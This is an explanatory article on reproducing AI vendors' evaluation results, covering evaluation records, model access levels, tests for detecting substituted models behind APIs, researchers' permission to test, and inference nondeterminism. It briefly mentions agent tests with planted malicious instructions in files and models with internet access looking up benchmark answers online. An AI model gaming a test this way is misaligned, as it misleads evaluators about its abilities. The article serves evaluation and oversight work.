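A benchmark's name does not fully identify the test, because vendors may use an early version, a subset of the questions or a different answer format. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). This 9-point improvement did not appear in the easier format. OpenAI did state which format it had used, so a careful reader could have matched it, but someone who knew only the benchmark's name could have concluded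 that o3's score was wrong by 15 points.

The record must identify the exact version of the harness code, usually by its commit hash, a string of characters that changes whenever the code does. The harness includes the template that wraps each request and the rules for reading the answer, and an update that seems trivial can change either one.

An agent's tools are part of the test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which members of the International Network tested two models as agents, in nine languages, on 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Most of the tasks came from seven public datasets. In some of these datasets, a language model simulated the tools. When the agent requested a file, that model generated the contents, so the same request could return different text each time.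 Because the testers wanted to compare languages, they replaced these tools with handwritten ones. They also reworded tasks from chatbot tests, changing "write instructions to do x" to "do x".

Both changes made sense, but an outsider who knew only the datasets' names would download different tasks and tools. If one agent failed and another passed, the cause might be a difference between two invented files. The record should therefore include the tools' code, or at least state whether the tools give fixed answers.

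The record should also state what the agent could reach over the network. Models with internet access have looked up benchmark answers online, and the International Network advises testers to switch access off unless the task needs it. If the vendor left access on and a third party reruns the test with it off, the third party will probably get a lower score.

The record should describe the environment the test actually ran in, which may differ from the planned one. Suppose the instructions for a cybersecurity test tell the model that it is in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. Anyone who rebuilt the test from those instructions would build a closed environment and run a different test. A log of outgoing connections is better evidence of the actual environment than the test plan.

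Limits on time and output length affect scores differently from test to test. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind reported tests of machine-learning research with a budget of either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but a task that takes an hour can be completed only in the two-hour runs. In a refusal test, a tight length limit can cut off a response after a polite introduction but before the harmful part, so that it looks like a refusal.

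### Attempts, elicitation and scoring

Vendors count attempts in different ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI reported some hacking tests as "pass@12", meaning the model passed a task if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Anthropic used five attempts for a set of virology questions, and Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests.

The number of attempts alone may not be enough. The vendor's 12 answers in 200 single tries fit two very different models. One always answers the same 12 requests and never the others, so with 12 tries each the rate would still be 6%. The other has a 6% chance of answering any request on any try, and with 12 tries each it would answer at least once on

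1 − (1 − 0.06)¹² ≈ 52%

of the requests. A malicious user would find the second model much more helpful. To tell the two apart, a third party needs results for each request over several tries, which this vendor never collected.

The record needs the history of elicitation as well as the final prompt. The International Network tells testers to document each change made while tuning a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings they later dropped. Suppose the vendor tried ten system prompts on the 200 requests and published only the result for the prompt with which the model answered the fewest. A third party who used that prompt would get about 6% again and would not learn that the model answered more requests with the other nine.

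When the judge is a model, the record needs most of the same entries for it as for the model under test: a snapshot, settings, instructions and the number of verdicts it gave on each output. Vendors retire old models, so a third party may have to use another judge. That can change the results, since models used as graders sometimes recognise answers from their own family and score them more generously, as McCaslin and colleagues note. The record should also show how often the judge agreed with people.

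The record must also state the scoring rule. In the joint exercise on agents, a refusal counted as a pass when the user asked for something malicious. But when the user's task was harmless and a file contained a planted malicious instruction, refusing the whole task counted as a failure. An outsider who scored every refusal as a pass would get a higher pass rate from the same transcripts.

Excluding cases changes the denominator of the vendor's results. Seah and colleagues define their pass rate as a share of all tasks, but exclude tasks that nobody could classify from the rate at which the judges disagreed with people. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader needs to know about them. If 20 of the vendor's 200 requests had failed for technical reasons, the 12 answers could be reported as 6% of all requests or 6.7% of the 180 that worked. A vendor can also leave out whole runs. The International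 Network recommends tagging each run as debugging, development or final. The tags are most convincing if the vendor added them before it saw the results, because it could otherwise relabel an embarrassing final run as debugging.

Transcripts let a third party check many of the other entries. They can show a date in the system prompt, responses that stop mid-sentence, or an error message that the judge misclassified as a refusal. They are less useful without the settings, because a transcript may not show the temperature or the code version.

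### Reporting standards and log formats

Several groups have tried to turn these requirements into standards. One of these, STREAM, has 28 criteria in six groups, and each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit. For full credit on elicitation, for instance, a vendor must report its methods, compute limits and sampling settings. The information must all be in the model's own report, so a vendor gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

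STREAM is more useful for judging a test than for repeating it. It calls for one example question, but not the full set, the code or the transcripts. Vendors can withhold dangerous details if they confirm they have shared them with an independent party and that party provides a statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model version, the harness or the test is private.

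NIST's voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and is for technical staff who run benchmark tests. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on the draft and comes closer to what a rerun needs. It recommends that testers keep the full logs of the model and the judge, along with the model version, the host, the commit hash and all relevant settings. The guidance is mainly about keeping these records rather than publishing them.

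Neither STREAM nor the International Network's guidance covers the vendor's refusal test. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and excludes red teaming, and the Network's guidance excludes refusal tests. Most of the entries they list would still apply to it.

Standards for narrower fields add other requirements. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a standard for testing models that write software. It would require testers to report the number of runs, the rule for when to stop, and a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true score). The stopping rule matters because a tester who stops as soon as the score looks good will tend to report a score that is too high.

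With log formats, the testing software writes the record as it runs, which is more reliable than having someone write up the settings weeks later. Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, stores the prompts, outputs, scores and configuration of each run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds on a shared format called Every Eval Ever, which accepts results from Inspect and other tools so that readers can compare them in one place.

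If the vendor gave a third party its Inspect log for the 6% test, the third party could probably rebuild most of the set-up in a day or so. The log would not record why the vendor chose those 200 requests, or whether it had run the test four times before. A log format also doesn't help outsiders if the vendor keeps its logs private.

### How complete published records are

Most published records are incomplete. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and checked whether each included the minimum information needed for a rerun. For an ordinary test, that minimum was only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these, and every agent test lacked the plan and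 the limits.

Vendors' records were less complete than third parties'. Across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had published a result, the third parties' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the vendors' had 0.0%. This probably overstates how secretive the vendors are. Many of the results came from leaderboards and automatic converters, so a temperature that a vendor mentioned deep in a PDF could easily have been lost on the way. But a third party who relies on these databases still lacks that information.

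In the same data, 181 groups of results each had scores from more than one organization for the same model and metric. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences are surely due to chance, which the threshold does not account for, but it is hard to tell which because so few settings were recorded.

Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote them. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately and settled their disagreements in a meeting with a third. The team then sent the results to the companies for comment. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by one or more companies, and the other seven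 were met by none. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

The reporting on individual tests was less complete than this total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report in spring 2025 was probably worse. Reporting may have improved since, particularly now that vendors have a checklist.

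Companies' disclosures are particularly weak on elicitation. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about it with what the EU's Code of Practice expects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some methods, such as giving the model tools or more attempts. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned". These companies may still have elicited their models well, since the Code requires good elicitation but does not require companies to publish the details. OpenAI said it used special training, harnesses and prompts "where relevant", but did not specify which tests it used them in.

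Broader transparency scores are a poor guide to whether anyone could rerun a test. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models. Most providers scored below 60%. xAI was among the best, at about 80%, even though the Future of Life Institute had found no mention of elicitation for its Grok-4. These results are compatible because the score covers everything from the release date to energy use, and gives refusals and red-teaming results one point each out of 100. A vendor could therefore score very well and publish nothing that would help with the 6% test.

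### A record for the 6% claim

The table shows a sample record for the vendor's test, with invented entries. The last column is a rough judgment, based on the studies above, of what a typical public report would include. Most of those studies covered ability tests, so reports on refusal tests may differ somewhat.

| Field | Entry in the vendor's record | Typical public report |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and host | Version of March 14, 2026, identical to the released model; vendor's own servers | Gives the product name, but often not the exact version |
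| Safeguards | Refusal training on; input and output filters on | Partly described |
| System prompt | Full text; date fixed at April 1, 2026 | Leaves it out |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; medium reasoning effort | Usually leaves them out |
| Task set | Version 1.2; 200 requests, 40 in each of five categories; file attached | Gives the number and perhaps the categories, but not the requests |
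| Harness | Commit hash; template attached | Leaves out the version |
| Tools and network | No tools; no internet access, confirmed from the connection log | Sometimes mentions tools; leaves out the network |
| Limits | 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and 60 seconds per response | Usually leaves them out |
| Attempts | One per request | Often given |
| Elicitation | Plain wording; three system prompts tried on 20 other requests | General description at best |
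| Judge | Snapshot, settings and instructions; half an answer counts as an answer; agreed with people on 93 of 100 responses | May name the judge; leaves out most of the rest |
| Runs and exclusions | Two debugging runs and one final run; four technical errors repeated; two blank responses counted as refusals | Leaves them out |
| Transcripts | All 200 responses, with the judge's verdicts | Leaves them out |

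A third party with only the typical report might try different set-ups until one matches the vendor's figure, but such a match would be weak evidence that the figure was right. Suppose the third party has the 200 requests but doesn't know whether the filters were on, whether there was a system prompt, whether the length limit was tight, how the judge treated half-answers, or what happened to blank responses. With just two options for each, there are 32 possible set-ups, and trying enough of them gives a good chance of finding one that produces about 6%, as the vendor reported.

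The vendor could close most of these gaps with little effort. The exact version, sampling settings, limits, number of attempts and exclusions would fit in a short paragraph, and none of them would help anyone misuse the model. The requests, transcripts and filter details are more sensitive. A third party negotiating with a vendor should ask for that paragraph first, because the vendor has little reason to refuse it and it would rule out many of the 32 set-ups.

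## Getting access to the same model

Even with a complete record of the 6% test, a third party needs the model that the vendor tested. That model can be hard to get because vendors and hosting companies often use one name for several different things.

### What one model name can cover

The tested version of a model may differ from the released one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change significantly even during the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside evaluations.

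Vendors also keep several versions of a model, including a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Filters add to the confusion because a vendor can change them at any time without changing the snapshot. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a closed system blocks something, an outsider can't easily tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface did it. If the 6% falls to 2% over a summer, the vendor may have retrained the model or only tightened a filter.

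Hosting companies make their own changes to the models they serve. A host may quantize a model to cut costs (store its numbers at lower precision so that it needs less computing power). It may also watermark the outputs or set a sampling parameter wrongly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's openly downloadable Llama models in summer 2024. Only two disclosed an optimization that changes the outputs. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests.

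A host can also serve the right model unreliably. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives examples from FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems. To keep the problems secure, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own servers. The model did equally well on both on public benchmarks, but so many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch scored it on a random sample of 100 problems. xAI's Grok 4 ran into errors on 8 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch generally counted such cases as wrong.

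Vendors and hosts eventually withdraw old models. Anyscale closed its Llama service in August 2024, after Gao and colleagues had collected their samples, so nobody can repeat the part of their study that used it. Other companies could still host Llama because anyone can download it, but only the vendor could bring back a closed snapshot.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known mismatch between a vendor's score and an outsider's involved several of these problems. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch published its own result of about 10%, Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

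The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Before the release, Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, had commented that the o3 announcement gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's result agrees with OpenAI's lower score, but the higher one made the headlines. Glazer did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score but listed possibilities such as tools, a better harness, extreme amounts of computing and a majority vote over many attempts. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model.

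Epoch AI later said the gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful internal harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. Epoch used 290 problems, and an earlier version of the benchmark had 180.

The different problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290, and the released o3 had solved those 45 and nothing else, it would still have scored 45/290 ≈ 15.5%. (No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives exactly 25.2%, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.)

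The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 and the released version in April 2025, on the same semi-private set of puzzles. The preview scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. Seven of the 100 medium results never came back and were counted as wrong, but the score would have been only 60% if all seven had been correct. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less compute per question than the preview. The change of model may have contributed less to the drop on FrontierMath than to the drop on these puzzles, because OpenAI said the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1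 dataset, and the released model was not directly trained on it.

The way OpenAI ran the test probably explains most of the gap. Both of OpenAI's scores came out months before the released version existed, so the switch to that version can't explain the difference between them.

OpenAI's role in the benchmark also raised suspicion. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. OpenAI could therefore have trained a model on the answers. But a model that had memorised them would probably have done well even with little computing, and OpenAI's lower score, from the run with less computing, was at most 10%.

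Nobody outside OpenAI can now reproduce the 25.2% score, because that would take the preview model, OpenAI's harness and the original problems, none of which the public ever had. Running the released o3 on the current benchmark would not help much either. In November 2025, Epoch raised tenfold the limit on how much text a model may use, because models increasingly exceeded it. In June 2026, it released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, this meant correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a higher score for o3 today might only reflect the corrections.

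The published claim can change too. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a draft for the press listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize benchmark, and the live page later listed 99.99%. A score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was at 83% the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said adjustments between draft and final versions are normal. A third party should save a dated copy of the claim before starting work, or it may check a number the vendor no longer reports.

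### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

An outsider usually reaches a model through an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns text. Asking the model what it is proves little, but the statistical pattern of its outputs depends on the model and its settings. Gao and colleagues used this to build a test that compares two samples of outputs for the same prompts, one from the API and one from a reference, such as the original weights running on the tester's own computer.

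The tester compares pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and counts the share of positions at which both have the same word piece or character. The distance between the two samples is then

distance = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the API sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples).

If the API serves the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two reference outputs match at 10% of positions on average, two API outputs at 12%, and a reference output and an API output at 9.5%. The distance is then 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. Statisticians call this kind of measure a maximum mean discrepancy.

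The distance will usually differ slightly from zero by chance, so the tester needs to know how large it gets when the model and settings are the same. One way to find out is to pool the two samples, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the tester concludes that the models or settings differ. This limits false alarms to about 5%. A tester who checks many APIs should use a stricter limit, because a 5% rate would produce one or two false alarms, on average, across 31 APIs that all serve the expected model and settings.

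In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 outputs per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit versions of a model, but most users would accept that difference in precision. Swaps to an entirely different model were easier to detect, and the test caught all of them except between some pairs of Llama models, where it succeeded only about 75% of the time. The swap comparisons used characters instead of word pieces, which makes detection harder, but many APIs return only plain text.

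Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models. They limited false alarms to 1% and flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Even so, they flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was roughly as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, at a distance of about 0.03. Together.ai had disclosed quantization but passed every test, so a pass does not prove that a host changed nothing. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, as disclosed in the paper.) Each test cost less than a dollar, so a third party could afford to run one before and after a longer evaluation.

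A flag shows that the outputs differ, but not why they differ or whether the benchmark score would change. On a set of programming problems, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in score differences between services. A third party that gets 9% instead of 6% from a flagged API should therefore find another host before disputing the vendor's result.

Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no reference weights. They can still compare the API with itself at an earlier date, which shows whether it has changed since then, but not whether it was serving the tested snapshot to begin with. A vendor could easily fix this by generating ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts on the day of the test and publishing them with the result. Outsiders would have to trust that the answers came from the tested snapshot, and harmless prompts might not reveal a new filter that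 acts only on dangerous topics. But the answers would probably reveal retraining. When Gao and colleagues lightly trained a Llama model on code, their test could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

#### Later tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed an alternative that takes only one output per prompt from the API. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester generates about 100 more from a reference copy and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the API's output. The ranks should spread out evenly if the models are the same, so bunching indicates a difference. Using one output per prompt keeps API query costs low, but the method needs the reference model's internal probabilities, so it suits open models best.

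Honest hosts can fail either kind of test if they use a different temperature or add a default system prompt, since both change the text without changing the model. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids some of these false accusations by checking which tool a model picks in a given situation, since small prompt changes rarely alter that choice. This method works only for models that use tools.

A dishonest host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If 10% of requests went to a model that answered 40% of harmful ones, the vendor's 6% would become 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 40% = 9.4%, while most individual outputs would look normal. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this partial substitution. When an honest host changes the settings, the whole batch of outputs tends to shift, whereas partial substitution leaves a few outputs that the claimed model would be very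 unlikely to produce. The method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and did better than adapted versions of the two earlier tests.

If the vendor cooperates, an auditor can hold secret material for recognising the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) applies this approach to the reasoning summaries that users can see. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals, but an outsider without the secret material has to trust the auditor.

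### Three levels of access

Some results can't be reproduced through a public API, even one that serves the right snapshot, because the vendor used a version or a technique that ordinary customers don't get. The EU's Code says evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards in the Code, namely "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The last column below is an inference from what each level includes.

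| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an outsider could reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs; earlier versions; helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; list of safeguards; the vendor's assertions about its own results | Refusal rates with and without filters, and scores of the helpful-only version, mostly with the outsider's own tasks |
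| AL2 | AL1, plus further training on chosen data, control over sampling, the probabilities of outputs, and the filters' responses | AL1, plus sampling settings and a detailed description of the vendor's methods | Results after training refusals away; scores calculated from probabilities; how often filters catch harmful requests; reruns of tests with public tasks |
| AL3 | AL2, plus the model's internal states and full access to the filters | AL2, plus full internal reports, transcripts and sets of adversarial prompts | Results based on the model's internals; reruns of the vendor's unpublished tests |

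AL1 and AL2 provide at least 20 business days of access, and AL3 provides a longer period. The probabilities available at AL2 reduce the need for sampling. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the tester can read the probability that the model picks the right letter instead of asking many times and counting the correct answers.

For the 6% test, a third party needs only enough model access to send text and read the answers, which AL1 allows. It also needs the 200 requests and the transcripts, which may not be available below AL3. Charnock and colleagues say that companies need not offer the same level in every respect, so the third party could ask for AL1 model access and the AL3 information about this one test. A vendor worried about theft of its model may find this easier to accept than full AL3, although it would still have to reveal the requests.

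More access increases the risk of leaks. Evaluators can sometimes work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities, and a leaked helpful-only version would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think vendors can manage these risks with restricted APIs, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. They also think AL2 is "clearly within reach" today.

In practice, evaluators have often received less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, too little time to rerun much. OpenAI once told the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but this gave nobody a way to check those results. As of January 2026, no external evaluators had tried AL3's access to internal states on a closed model.

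### Permission to run the test

A third party without a special arrangement has to use an ordinary account and accept the vendor's terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. These terms are meant to stop behavior like sending 200 harmful requests, whatever the sender's purpose.

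Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts for fear of the consequences. Both choices make the work harder for others to reproduce. That evidence comes partly from informal discussions among colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

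A suspension can distort a result as well as delay it. If the requests are sent category by category, with 40 in each, and the vendor suspends the account after 80 of the 200, the third party will have tested only the first two categories. Sending the requests in random order guards against this, since the first 80 would then be a random sample of all 200.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers a legal and a technical "safe harbor." The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting weaknesses. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To prevent criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets protected accounts, or keep the decision and offer a transparent appeal. The proposal covers only released systems,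 so it would not have helped anyone test the o3 preview.

Many companies already had access programs for selected researchers. Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part and may favor people it knows or agrees with.

Much of the access vendors have granted since then still goes to selected testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safeguards and details of how they work. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 and provided computing credits, without a confidentiality agreement or any control over what Epoch published. Even the EU's Code, which bans retaliation, lets each signatory set the criteria for free access. None of these arrangements protects a student who sends the 200 requests from a personal account.

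A third party should read the vendor's current terms and ask for written permission that covers the harmful requests, the account and the right to publish. The permission should also name the model snapshot and say how long it will stay available, because otherwise the vendor may replace the model halfway through the test. If the model's weights are open and the license allows the test, the third party can avoid most of these problems by running the model on its own machines.

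## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A third party with the right snapshot, a complete record and permission to test can send the same 200 requests twice, and the model may answer 10 the first time and 14 the second. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because language models usually generate words partly at random. The computers that run them also make tiny rounding errors, which vary with how busy those computers are. Testers can sometimes switch off the randomness in word choice, but the rounding errors are harder to control.

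### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token it knows a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, which has the score *z*ᵢ, is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and moves on to the next one. This process is called sampling.

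Suppose the reply to one of the 200 requests can start with either "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "Sure" has a 12% chance. At 0.5 its chance falls to 2%, and at 2 it rises to 27%. Many testers also set a cutoff called top-p, which rules out unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the software draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

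The draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence of random-looking numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed repeats the draws, but rounding errors can still change the probabilities. In the example at temperature 1, the software might pick "Sorry" whenever the random number is below 0.881. If the number is 0.880, the reply starts with "Sorry". If a rounding error lowers the threshold to 0.879, the same seed gives "Sure".

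At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method testers call greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the scores still vary slightly between runs, so the outputs can also differ.

Greedy decoding, at temperature zero, can also change the result of a test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, averaged over ten runs each. Devstral 2 solved about 64% either way. A third party that switches to temperature zero to get steadier outputs may therefore be running a different test from the vendor's.

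### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits and a power that shows where the decimal point goes. They round off the remaining digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. There is an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company:

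(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the first line, 10²⁰ takes up all the available digits, so adding 0.1 leaves it unchanged. On the second line, the two large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. The company also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Language models are especially prone to rounding differences because they usually run in BF16, a compact format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. BF16 rounds 1.00012 to 1, while the larger FP32 format keeps about seven digits. Producing one token can take billions of additions, so there are many chances for a different order of addition to change the scores.

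### From a busy server to a different answer

The order of the additions changes because servers handle many requests at once:

1. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from several customers together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The chip divides each long sum among its many cores, and the fastest way to do this depends on the batch size. A sum of 1,000 numbers might stay on one core when the batch is large, but go to four cores, 250 numbers each, when it is small. This changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding error.
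3. The error changes the tokens' scores slightly. Usually the same token still wins, but sometimes two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked the other word.
4. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one different word can send the rest of the answer in another direction.

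Thinking Machines Lab argues that a customer sees different outputs because other people's requests keep changing the batch in which the prompt is processed. On this account, a server that received exactly the same batch again would return exactly the same answers. A common explanation, roughly the one Yuan and colleagues give, is that the total depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab considers this mostly wrong because the programs that run language models rarely add numbers in order of arrival. When it multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

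The company tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

It then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences, at least for this model and prompt.

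The fix makes generation slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Most vendors would not want to slow their service that much just to make outputs repeatable, but the delay would matter little for a test of 200 requests.

### How far the results move

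Changing the hardware has a similar effect to changing the batch. In a NeurIPS study, Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the chips that run most AI models), two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. Results varied most when a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In BF16, the standard deviation of its score across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points. The length of its answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

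Nine percentage points on a 30-problem test is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between set-ups. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME.

Running everything in FP32 removed the variation on AIME and cut the share of differing answers on the larger set to 2.2%, but it doubled the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores most of the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

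Computing with more digits reduces the number of words changed by near-ties, but no level of precision stops the changes altogether. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million points in models' answers. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of these points, so the leading token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. It was below 0.001 at about one point in 10,000. Ten times more precision therefore gives about ten times fewer changed words.

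In BF16, switching between GPU types typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. Across three types of Nvidia GPU, this changed the text of 31% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a single GPU, up to 25% of answers differed between runs only because the make-up of the batches had changed.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) looked at the probabilities instead of the text. They ran four models 50 times in each set-up, changing the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar across all four models and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

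The formula for the probabilities explains this. If two tokens compete and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount *d*, the probability *p* of the first changes by about

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*.

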